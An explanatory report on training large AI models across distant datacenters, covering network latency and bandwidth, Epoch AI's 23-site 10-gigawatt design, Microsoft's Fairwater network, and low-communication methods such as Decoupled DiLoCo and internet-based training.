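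The simulated delay was only 5 milliseconds in each direction. It could make a step 26 times longer only if the run waited for it many times in a row or had very short steps. A six-second step like Llama 3's would need 30,000 such delays, one after another. The simulated datacenters synchronised layer by layer, but GPT-3 has only 96 layers, so a full round trip for each layer would add about one second per step, even if all other work stopped during it. The simulated steps were therefore probably far shorter than those of a large run. The heavier penalty for H100s fits this, because a faster chip finishes its step sooner while the delay stays the same.

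Doubling the bandwidth between the datacenters hardly helped, at least in a simulation with 256 GPUs. The delay came from the time signals took to travel between the sites, which more bandwidth doesn't shorten.

Papavasileiou and colleagues conclude that 10 to 100 km is the best range for linking two clusters. They also recommend hollow-core fibre, which carries light through air, about 50% faster than through glass. In their simulation, this reduced the slowdown from 26-fold to 17-fold, which is still far too slow to be practical. For a run that exchanges gradients in a few large transfers, the fibre would save a few milliseconds per step. The simulation is best read as a warning about software designed for short links, and NVIDIA's test is a better guide to what carefully designed software can do.

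The type of link can matter more than its length. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) lists typical values for four situations. It calculates the first two from the best equipment on sale and takes the last two from measurements of ordinary cloud services.

| Connection | Latency | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Datacenters on one campus | up to 10 microseconds | 800 gigabits per second per port |
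| Campuses up to about 40 km apart | 10 to 200 microseconds | 200 gigabits per second per port |
| Rented machines in one cloud region | about 1 millisecond | about 11 gigabits per second |
| Rented machines in different cloud regions | 30 to 100 milliseconds | 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second |

A developer who simply rents GPUs in two cloud regions gets the connection in the last row, and is in roughly the same position as the ten unconnected sites in the first example. NVIDIA must have had a far better connection between Chicago and Ashburn.

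Chen and colleagues prefer pipeline parallelism to data parallelism between sites. They calculate that a Llama 3 gradient contains about 24 times as many numbers as the layer outputs that would cross the link. But they count only one micro-batch per copy of the model, and Llama 3 had 16, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5. With Meta's own pipeline, which would have crossed the link many times per micro-batch, the layer outputs would have contained more numbers than the gradient. Chen and colleagues' scheduling method makes pipelines more tolerant of delay, and it cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with ordinary schedules using the same memory. But they assumed at most about four datacenters, so their argument doesn't extend easily to a run on 23.

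### Epoch AI's run on 23 sites

Epoch AI asked whether a company could train a model with 10 gigawatts of power, more than any US power plant can produce, without drawing it all from one place. Its design puts datacenters next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

The size of the run follows from the power supply:

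| Quantity | Value | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of 72 GPUs (GB200 NVL72) | 51,000 | 10 gigawatts at 196 kilowatts per rack, with cooling |
| GPUs | 3.7 million | 72 per rack |
| Training compute | about 5e28 FLOP | 100 days at 30% of the 8-bit peak |
| Parameters | 72 trillion, of which 4 trillion active | chosen to fit the compute |
| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion | 500 per active parameter |
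| Batch size | 1.1 billion tokens | estimated critical batch size for that much data |
| Steps | 1.8 million | tokens ÷ batch size |
| Time to compute a step | 4.8 seconds | 100 days ÷ steps |

The run would be about 100 times as large as Grok 4's, the largest known training run when Epoch AI made the calculation in 2025. Epoch AI assumed the run would be pure pretraining because that is the hardest case. A real company would probably use much of the compute for reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are easier to spread across sites.

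Each site processes a share of the batch that matches its computing power. The sites then add up their gradients by passing partial sums around the ring in both directions at once. They divide the gradient into 23 parts so that every link is busy all the time. With this method, each link carries roughly one full gradient in each direction per step, however many sites there are. In a 16-bit format, that is

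72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits.

Epoch AI gives each link a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic. The exchange then takes

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 0.19 + 0.024 seconds,

which Epoch AI rounds to 220 milliseconds. The equipment at each site adds another 28 microseconds, which is negligible for 23 sites but would matter for thousands. If none of the exchange overlapped with computation, each step would be about 5% longer and the run would last 105 days instead of 100. NVIDIA's test suggests that a good part of it could overlap, so this is a pessimistic figure.

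The network is cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates that laying 4,800 km of fibre would cost about $290 million, nearly all of it for digging, and that the switches would cost $120 million, for a total of $410 million. The datacenters would cost about $90 billion, and the racks another $150 billion. Even if the network cost ten times Epoch AI's estimate, it would account for less than 2% of the project's cost.

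The racks could send that much data. The smallest site would have about 1,530 racks, with enough network ports for 44 petabits per second in total. Two links of 6 petabits per second each would use a little over a quarter of that, leaving the rest for traffic inside the site.

The design makes two other favourable assumptions, but it would still work without either one. Meta added up Llama 3's gradients in 32 bits, and doing the same here would double the sending time and raise the exchange to about 8.5% of a step. Epoch AI also assumes that a damaged packet adds a delay of about one millisecond, because only the hop where it was lost has to resend it. In Meta's simulations, long links were much slower with an ordinary protocol that resent the lost packet and everything after it.

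### The same design with a smaller batch

The assumption that matters most is the batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. With the largest batch it cites from an actual run, DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens, the same 2,000 trillion tokens would take about 32 million steps, and each step would have to last

100 days ÷ 32 million ≈ 0.27 seconds.

The exchange would still take 0.22 seconds, because that time depends on the size of the model. This is about 80% of the computing time, and without overlap the run would last 181 days. Overlap would help less than before, because the backward pass takes only about 0.18 seconds of each step.

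Without overlap, no amount of extra bandwidth could meet Epoch AI's 5% target, because light takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring, which is 9% of a 0.27-second step. Tripling every link would cost about $300 million more and use most of the ports at the smallest site, and the exchange would still take a third of a step.

But this comparison is somewhat unfair to smaller batches, because large ones waste data. The last column of the table corrects for this using McCandlish and colleagues' formula. It shows how long a run would take to reach the same loss as Epoch AI's, assuming the critical batch size is 1.1 billion and no communication overlaps with computation.

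| Batch size (tokens) | Time to compute a step | Exchange relative to computing time | Days for 2,000 trillion tokens | Days to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million (Llama 3) | 0.07 s | 300% | 403 | 205 |
| 63 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.27 s | 81% | 181 | 96 |
| 250 million | 1.1 s | 20% | 120 | 74 |
| 500 million | 2.2 s | 10% | 110 | 80 |
| 1.1 billion (Epoch AI) | 4.8 s | 5% | 105 | 105 |

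A sensible developer would therefore choose something in between and accept that the exchange takes perhaps a fifth as long as the computing. The developer would lose more than 5% to distance but get a better training run.

The table overstates how well the smallest batches would perform, because the calculation leaves out what happens inside each site. With 63 million tokens per step, each rack of 72 GPUs would have only about 1,200 tokens to work on, whereas each server of eight much slower GPUs had 8,192 in the Llama 3 run. The chips would spend much of their time moving data even if all 51,000 racks stood on one campus. So a run of this size needs very large batches even at a single site, and a company that can train effectively with them can also tolerate the distance between sites. If the critical batch size stops growing well below a billion tokens, 3.7 million GPUs will be hard to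 use on one model wherever they are.

### Failures in a run of 3.7 million GPUs

Epoch AI assumes that coordinating the chips inside each datacenter is a solved problem. But at Meta's failure rate for Muse Wonder, a run on 3.7 million GPUs would fail every 46 seconds, or about once every ten steps, which is far too often for the recovery method Meta has tested.

This objection is mostly about the size of the run, since a single 10-gigawatt campus would have as many chips and as many failures. Spreading the run across sites adds links that can break, but it may also limit the damage if the other sites can keep training when one fails, as the groups in Meta's test did. If the largest site failed, the run would lose about 8% of its chips until that site came back.

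### Why spread a run at all?

The main reason to spread training across distant sites is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) estimates that the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some places could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work".

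Grids have much unused capacity, but it is scattered. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and many plants stand idle the rest of the time. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, the largest on Epoch AI's list, generates 2% of its potential annual output. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if new datacenters reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year. An operator training a model across many sites could shift work from one site to the others during those hours.

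Connecting a load of more than 200 megawatts to the grid also takes over 55 months, according to Epoch AI. Utilities are wary of large requests because an AI company might go bankrupt or need less power than it ordered, and a few hundred megawatts are easier to resell than ten gigawatts. Companies can avoid the wait by using their own generators, as xAI and Meta did at first, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI datacenter with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power when it wrote its analysis. Even the strongest transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

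Synchronous training causes sudden swings in power demand, which can reach hundreds of megawatts in the largest clusters. If the run were spread across several sites, the swings would still happen at the same time, but each grid would have to absorb only its share. This works only if the sites are on different grids. A paper on power stabilisation that Lockwood quotes describes training jobs that occupy several datacenters on the same grid.

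The 23-site design would still face some of these problems. All of its sites are larger than 200 megawatts, so they would also join the slow queue unless they could connect directly to the plants beside them. The spare capacity on Epoch AI's list adds up to 10.03 gigawatts, so the 10-gigawatt design uses practically all of it. Epoch AI admits that these particular plants are unlikely to have that much to spare, and presents the list as a sign that similar amounts exist nearby.

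Smaller sites are easier to place, but 23 of them would mean following 23 sets of local rules, finding skilled workers for each site, and getting permits for a cable through many states. Using existing cables would make the cable permits easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points to the large amount of "dark fibre", cable already in the ground that no one is using. Most of the fibre budget in Epoch AI's design is for digging, so dark fibre could save a good part of that budget as well as time.

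### Why companies still prefer one large site

Epoch AI is confident that distance is manageable, but it expects companies to choose one campus whenever they can. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software for saving checkpoints, scheduling work and synchronising sites. These problems can be solved, but solving them takes engineers' time while they are also trying to make the model work.

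A single large campus also keeps a developer's options open, though nobody knows how much that flexibility is worth. Any training method that works across distant sites will work on one campus, but not every method that works on one campus will work across distant sites. A developer who builds 23 sites is relying on the best methods of the next several years to tolerate limited communication between them. Current trends favour that choice, since reinforcement learning and synthetic data need less communication, but a new method that needs more would give the owner of one big campus an advantage.

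Epoch AI predicts single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and networks of sites for anything above 10 gigawatts, with each site supplying between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Between 1 and 10 gigawatts, the choice will presumably depend on what the local utility allows. Some developers apparently hope to reach 10 gigawatts at a single site. Crusoe, which builds datacenters for AI companies, says its planned 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to that size.

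### What Microsoft has built at Fairwater

Microsoft has gone furthest in building a long-distance network for training. Its Fairwater AI datacenters share a common design, and the first two are in Wisconsin and Atlanta. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, slightly more than the distance in NVIDIA's test.

Each site is designed to make its GPUs behave as a single cluster. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a network with only two layers of switches connects racks of up to 72 GPUs at 800 gigabits per second per GPU, twice the speed of the ports in the Llama 3 cluster. The buildings have two storeys to shorten the cables between racks.

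Microsoft has connected its sites with the AI WAN, a wide-area network reserved for AI work. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company had to spread the work, and put the second site so far away, because of the availability of land and power. The company added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year by laying new cables and reusing ones it had bought earlier. If it counted each strand in a cable separately, as the industry usually does, a 700-mile route with about 170 strands would account for all of it. Epoch AI's ring would need about 700,000 miles by the same measure.

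Lockwood quotes Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, as saying in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits per second. Microsoft didn't say how much of this is available between any two sites. The 16-bit gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters is 32 terabits, so sending it would take 0.08 seconds at the full rate and 0.8 seconds at a tenth of it. Meta's steps on 100,000 GPUs last about 20 seconds, so either rate would be fast enough for such a run. For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, the exchange would take almost three seconds of a 4.8-second step, even at the full rate.

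Sites close to each other get a better connection. On a tour of the Atlanta site for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Guthrie said that another Fairwater datacenter under construction nearby would share a one-petabit network with it, and that the AI WAN would link both to Wisconsin. Microsoft is therefore building the same hierarchy as Google and Meta, plus another level that connects sites over longer distances.

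### What Microsoft has shown

Microsoft's executives describe training across these sites as the purpose of the network. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said on the same tour that "you literally run a training job with all of them getting aggregated." In Microsoft's announcement, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer for Azure, said developers need to train across several regions, and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because no one else had reached Microsoft's scale. But Microsoft's announcements don't name any model that it or OpenAI trained in Atlanta and Wisconsin at once, or give a figure for efficiency across the link like NVIDIA's 96%.

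The dates make such a run unlikely in the first months. Microsoft announced the linked "superfactory" in November 2025, a month after the Atlanta site began operating. The first building in Wisconsin did not start up until April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) declared it fully operational that June.

Public information about particular models points to training at single sites. OpenAI says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it trained GPT-5.5 at its site in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that the MRC network technology runs in Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, and that OpenAI has used it to train several models. During one recent run, engineers restarted four switches without warning the team running the training. This is decent evidence that the networks inside these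 sites work for frontier training. But MRC connects chips within a cluster, so its success is little evidence about training across the 700 miles between clusters.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. The company trained the base version on about 8,000 GB200 GPUs in "a single logical cluster at one site". Most of the training took place in Phoenix, Arizona, and the pretraining run achieved 90% goodput. The team wanted identical chips, a stable network layout and predictable storage, so that differences between experiments would come from the model rather than the hardware. Epoch AI had predicted much the same preference for simplicity. But by the rule of six, the main phase took only about 6e24 FLOP, a sixth of Llama 3's total, and didn't need a second site, so the use of one site isn't evidence that the long-distance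 link fails.

One site may also have been enough for larger models. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Fairwater Atlanta alone could perform about 70 times GPT-4's training compute in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the Wisconsin site's first building has as much computing power as 446,000 H100s, and projects ten times that for the whole campus in 2028. The 2028 projection may be too early, since it assumes that the second building will be ready in February 2027, while Microsoft gives 2028. Microsoft is enlarging its biggest campus while also connecting its campuses, as one would expect if it considers long-distance training possible but less desirable than training at one site.

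Microsoft also intends to use the network to move different kinds of work between sites, including reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, so that fewer GPUs stand idle. The network will therefore be useful even if no one trains a single model across it synchronously, and heavy traffic between Atlanta and Wisconsin would not prove that the two sites were sharing a pretraining run.

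## Decoupled DiLoCo: training groups of chips that rarely synchronise

The synchronous runs described so far all exchange gradients at every step, so Google, Meta and Microsoft have built fast links between their buildings and campuses. Low-communication training instead lets groups of chips train separately for many steps and merge their weights occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

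DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to training in one cluster, so a developer needs to know how good the resulting model is, as well as how fast training runs.

### Inner steps and the outer gradient

At the start of a DiLoCo run, every group of chips has an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Each group trains its copy as usual for *H* steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. By then the copies differ, and the groups have to reconcile them.

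DiLoCo treats the change in each copy as if it were a gradient. Let θ₀ be the weights that all *M* groups started from, and θₘ the weights of group *m* after its *H* steps. The outer gradient is the average change:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ₀ − θₘ), summed over all *M* groups

new weights = OuterOpt(θ₀, Δ).

OuterOpt is the rule for applying the outer gradient. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradient is the average of the differences, 0.10 and 0.06, which is 0.08. Subtracting it from the starting weight gives 0.92, the plain average of the two copies. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. If earlier merges also lowered this weight, momentum pushes it further down. Using momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

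The groups communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments used values of *H* up to 500 with only a small loss in performance.

If Meta had split the Llama 3 run between two sites joined by a 10-gigabit line, exchanging gradients at every step would have meant at least 16 minutes of waiting for every six seconds of work. With 500 inner steps between exchanges, each site would compute for 50 minutes and then spend about 22 minutes sending its 1.62 terabytes of weight differences. The chips would be busy about 70% of the time, assuming that a model of this size still trains well when the sites synchronise so rarely.

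### Merging one fragment at a time

The chips sit idle for those 22 minutes because the original method sends all the differences at once. It reduces total traffic but not peak traffic.

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and merges them at different times. With 24 fragments and a cycle of 24 steps, the groups merge one fragment per step, and each weight once every 24 steps. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the merged version a few steps later. This short delay hardly affects the model. In the Llama 3 example, spreading the same traffic evenly over 50 minutes would require only 4.3 gigabits per second, so the 10-gigabit line could carry it without making the groups wait.

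Streaming DiLoCo still needs every group to take part in each merge. A slow group delays the others, and a failed one can stop them.

### Training on without the slowest group

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this dependence. Their system, developed at Google, adds a central program called the syncer and works as follows:

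1. Each group trains on its own data. After every step, it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits for a minimum number of groups to report. In most of the experiments the minimum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer, at most about one step, so that more groups can contribute.
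4. The syncer collects the fragment from the groups that reported, combines their versions and applies the outer update.
5. It sends the new fragment to all groups. Each group overwrites its own version when the new one arrives, and keeps training in the meantime.

The syncer does little arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary CPUs, which fail less often than AI chips.

Groups can have done different amounts of work by the time they merge, so the syncer weights each group's contribution by the number of tokens it processed multiplied by its number of tokens per step. A group that takes half as many steps of normal size gets half the normal weight, while one that takes the normal number of steps with half as many tokens in each gets a quarter, because its gradients were also noisier.

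After a short interruption, a group resumes with slightly old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long one, it copies the weights and optimiser state from a healthy group, which continues training during the transfer.

Older asynchronous training methods apply late gradients to weights that have changed since those gradients were computed. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips applies its gradients only to the weights they were computed for, and only the merging across groups happens late.

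The short wait in the third step was essential. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups with two kinds of TPU. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and they added another 10% of random variation. They scored the models on seven text tests and seven tests with images.

| Rule for merging | Goodput | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
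| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one group | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one group, then briefly for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the extra wait, most merges included only one group, and the model was much worse. The method works well when groups usually merge with each other but don't have to.

Adding groups would also shrink every outer update, because the groups' weight differences point in almost unrelated directions. The average of eight equally long differences at right angles to each other is only about 35% as long as each of them. With 16 groups, it is 25% as long. Douillard and colleagues average the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the size of the update about the same. With 16 groups, this raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6 and the text score from 52.7 to 54.5.

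### Goodput with a million simulated chips

The decoupled version is mainly meant to cope with chip failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated runs on up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Each failure takes out a whole slice of chips for a while, and reconfiguring the system takes tens of seconds.

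The first two rows of the table show ordinary synchronous training. When a slice fails, "elastic" training drops it and continues with the others, as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

| Training method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, not elastic | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, elastic | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
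| 2 decoupled groups | 94% | 88% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 decoupled groups | 96% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 decoupled groups | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 decoupled groups | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, eight groups do about 1.5 times as much useful work as elastic synchronous training and 3.3 times as much as training without elasticity. At least one group is training almost all the time. The groups lose 12% of their potential work because some chips have failed or are recovering.

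The pattern in the table arises because a group with an eighth of the chips fails an eighth as often, and each failure stops only that group. Eight groups totalling 1.2 million chips therefore have about the same goodput (88%) as one group of 150,000.

The assumed failure rate is pessimistic. Meta's Muse Wonder run had one interruption per 5.4 years of GPU time, so a million GPUs with that record would fail about as often as 190,000 of the simulated chips. With that many simulated chips, goodput is 80% to 88% for elastic training and 96% to 98% for eight decoupled groups. Decoupling would then produce 10% to 20% more useful work, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the one in the headline comparison. The gain would be larger for a company whose recoveries take minutes, as Meta's did in its test on 98,000 GPUs.

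No one has run the method on a million real chips. Douillard and colleagues ran the training experiments on the order of a thousand chips and reduced the batch size whenever a simulated failure would have disabled some of them.

### Model quality up to 9 billion parameters

The next table compares models trained on eight decoupled groups of chips with models from ordinary synchronous training, both without failures. For the smallest model, the paper gives conflicting averages of the same test scores, and the table uses the ones that match the individual scores.

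| Model | Training tokens | Text, synchronous | Text, decoupled | Images, synchronous | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

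Douillard and colleagues conclude that the method matches synchronous training at every size, which is fair for text. On images, the decoupled models were slightly worse in all three shorter runs, by up to 2.1 points, but the difference disappeared or reversed in the two longer ones. Frontier runs use far more data per parameter than the shorter runs did, so it is encouraging that the gap closed in the longer runs.

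Failures did not visibly reduce model quality any further. With interruptions as frequent as those simulated for 1.2 million chips, the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters also did about as well as the same model trained synchronously. This was less certain in advance, because each group of chips can balance the load among the experts only for its own data.

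The researchers then gave three versions of the 5-billion-parameter model the same further training, to see whether the pretraining method had left hidden weaknesses. On a test of general knowledge, the synchronous model scored 21.4 and the decoupled one 18.6. On school mathematics, the synchronous model scored 23.8 and the decoupled one 35.4, but a second decoupled model, trained with simulated failures, scored only 28.7. Differences this large and inconsistent are probably mostly noise.

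### Bandwidth and distance

Reducing bandwidth was a secondary aim, but the savings are large. An appendix to the paper gives the calculated bandwidth, in gigabits per second, needed to keep the chips computing 90% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model.

| Datacenters | Time to compute a step | Synchronous | Decoupled, 16-bit | Decoupled, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 104 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
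| 2 | 5 seconds | 21 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1 second | 183 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 5 seconds | 37 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The 16-bit version needs about a sixtieth of the bandwidth of synchronous training. The bandwidth needed grows in proportion to model size. Two sites training a model the size of Llama 3 405B with six-second steps, and merging every weight once every 24 steps, would need about 45 gigabits per second in each direction, compared with the 3.2 terabits per second calculated earlier for a synchronous run.

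Compressing the weight differences to four bits per number cuts the traffic to a quarter. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the loss by only 0.09% and hardly changed the text score, but the image score fell from 36.6 to 34.4. Compressing to two bits raised the loss by 32%.

Compressing this much may be harder when the merged weights also arrive late. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (Lu, Li et al., 2025) proved that in a related method that applies compressed gradients several steps late, the harm from compression grows exponentially with the delay. Decoupled DiLoCo sends weight differences and allows a delay of only about two steps, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But the proof is a reason not to assume that four-bit compression will work with very long delays.

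Douillard and colleagues also tested the method over real distances. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Training was about as fast as with all eight groups in one datacenter. Synchronous training across the same sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because they had not reserved the extra bandwidth that anyone planning a large synchronous run would. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia is a fairer test of synchronous training over a good link, but Google's is better evidence of what is possible over links that nobody built for training.

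In principle, the clusters could be much further apart. Suppose a company trained a model with 32 billion parameters on two clusters 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, connected at 25 gigabits per second. A signal would take at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far in fibre, which is tolerable if the exchanges are few and large. Bandwidth would be the tighter limit, because sending one 16-bit number for each weight would take about 20 seconds. The chips in an ordinary synchronous run would therefore spend most of their time waiting for the network, unless the steps were very long. If the clusters sent a twenty-fourth of the weights per step, each transfer would take less than a second.

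### Adding spare chips during a run

A fleet usually has some chips that are free only part of the time. Douillard and colleagues tested whether a training run could use them. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four groups of chips, and added between one and twelve more groups for half of the work to simulate chips becoming free every night. All the runs used the same amount of compute, so the benefit of extra chips was an earlier finish. The table shows training time relative to a run without extra chips.

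| Extra chips | Synchronous | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Adding chips made the synchronous run slower unless the number of chips more than doubled. The run paused while new chips received the current weights, and its gradients then travelled over more links with no reserved bandwidth. The decoupled run got faster with every addition, and its scores stayed about the same.

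The decoupled times equal the theoretical best. For example, a run that has twice the chips for half the work takes 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 of the original time. Such an exact match suggests that the times were modelled rather than measured, and a real run would presumably take a little longer. The result still matters for the difference between a fleet and a training cluster, because a company could lend a run chips that it can't commit for months.

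### The cost of adding groups

Eight groups may be enough for a company with eight large sites. Chips spread across hundreds of smaller sites would need many more groups, and the evidence for training with that many is less favourable.

In Google's experiments, the 2-billion-parameter model did as well on text when trained on 16 groups of chips as on eight, but its image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more data to reduce this drop.

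Charles and colleagues studied the question for the earlier, synchronous form of DiLoCo in 2025. Epoch AI interprets their results as showing that going from one group to eight is equivalent to reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extends this to 10,000 groups by assuming the same loss for every further eightfold increase, which gives a total reduction by a factor of six. The table applies the same rule to other cases.

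| Number of groups | Compute needed for the same result | Share of compute that is effective |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 64% |
| 23 | 1.8 times | 54% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 26% |
| 10,000 | 6 times | 17% |

On this estimate, the company with ten unconnected sites in the first example could train one model with the equivalent of 2.2e27 FLOP, about six times what its best single site could do, instead of ten models with 3.5e26 each. It would lose more than a third of its compute to the method, but without DiLoCo or much faster links it could not use the other nine sites to train that model.

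DiLoCo's bandwidth savings matter less to a company that can build fast links. In Epoch AI's design with 23 sites, synchronous training would take only 5% longer because of the distance. DiLoCo would reduce the bandwidth needed on each link from 6 petabits to about 10 terabits per second, less than half the capacity of one fibre pair. But the whole network accounts for well under 1% of the project's cost, so the savings on fibre wouldn't justify losing almost half of the effective compute. For frontier developers, the case for DiLoCo therefore depends mainly on failures, spare chips and the time it takes to lay cable.

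The rule may well be too pessimistic for newer versions. A 1.5-fold loss of compute should be visible in Google's scores. Ten times as much data raised the 2-billion-parameter model's average by 6.7 points on text and 9.6 on images, so a factor of 1.5 would change the scores by roughly 1.2 and 1.7 points. With eight groups, the decoupled model either did better on text or lost fewer points than that. Only the 5-billion-parameter model lost as much on images, and only in its shorter run. The better merging method may explain part of the improvement, and so may merging every weight once in 24 steps instead of once in hundreds.

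Larger model size probably helps too. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo improves more with size than synchronous training does. Douillard and colleagues report the same tendency, but their scores for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters are too noisy to establish a trend. On text, the two larger models did slightly better than the synchronous models, and the smallest did slightly worse.

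Google's quality comparisons are still far below frontier scale. By the rule of six, the largest used about 3e22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3 405B. No frontier-scale run is publicly known to have used DiLoCo or one of its successors. Lu and colleagues mention DeepLink, a Chinese project that trained a model with more than 100 billion parameters in two cities over 1,500 km apart, but it is unclear whether it used a method like DiLoCo.

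### A whole model in every group

Each group of chips in DiLoCo has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a company can't assemble a large training cluster from arbitrarily small groups. If a group held only half the layers, it would need results from another group for every micro-batch, and DiLoCo is designed to avoid such frequent communication between groups.

A group also stores the running averages that its optimiser uses to update the weights. Douillard and colleagues count the weights and these averages together as three times the size of the weights alone. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design, that is about 430 terabytes in a 16-bit format, which would fill the memory of 5,400 H100s. The smallest of the 23 sites would have about 110,000 newer GPUs and could easily hold a copy. A cluster of a thousand chips could not hold one, so it could not join the run however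 good its connection.

Each group also has to be fast enough on its own, because adding groups increases the amount of data the run processes at a time but doesn't shorten any group's training steps. A group much slower than the others contributes little to each merge. The method therefore suits a company with several big sites much better than one with the same number of chips in many small clusters.

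A different approach is to split the model itself between distant machines and compress the data they exchange. In its largest test of this idea, Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Volunteers contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs on internet connections, and joined or left whenever they liked.

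The model was divided into seven pipeline stages, so a contributor's machine needed to hold only one of them. Agora compressed the data passed between stages about a hundredfold. Machines with the same stage trained their copies separately and occasionally averaged a small fraction of the weights in the background, much as in DiLoCo. The run was 63% as efficient as a comparable one on H100s in a datacenter, and its final loss was close to the centralised version's. That is impressive for such poor connections, but by the rule of six the run used only about 2.6e22 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times less than Llama 3 405B.

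### Training over the ordinary internet

Pluralis is one of several groups trying to train large models without a big datacenter. The obstacle is slow internet connections. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years if the machines exchanged full gradients at every step.

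In 2024, Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. According to Lu and colleagues, the run used up to 112 H100s in five countries. Each group trained separately for 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then the groups spent seven minutes exchanging weight differences in an 8-bit format. They were computing about 84% of the time, and streaming the weights in fragments during training could have avoided most of this wait.

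Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't limit such runs for some time, because developers haven't yet combined many of the known ways to reduce traffic. The scale of internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training was growing fivefold a year. But at the end of 2025, the largest internet runs still used only about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

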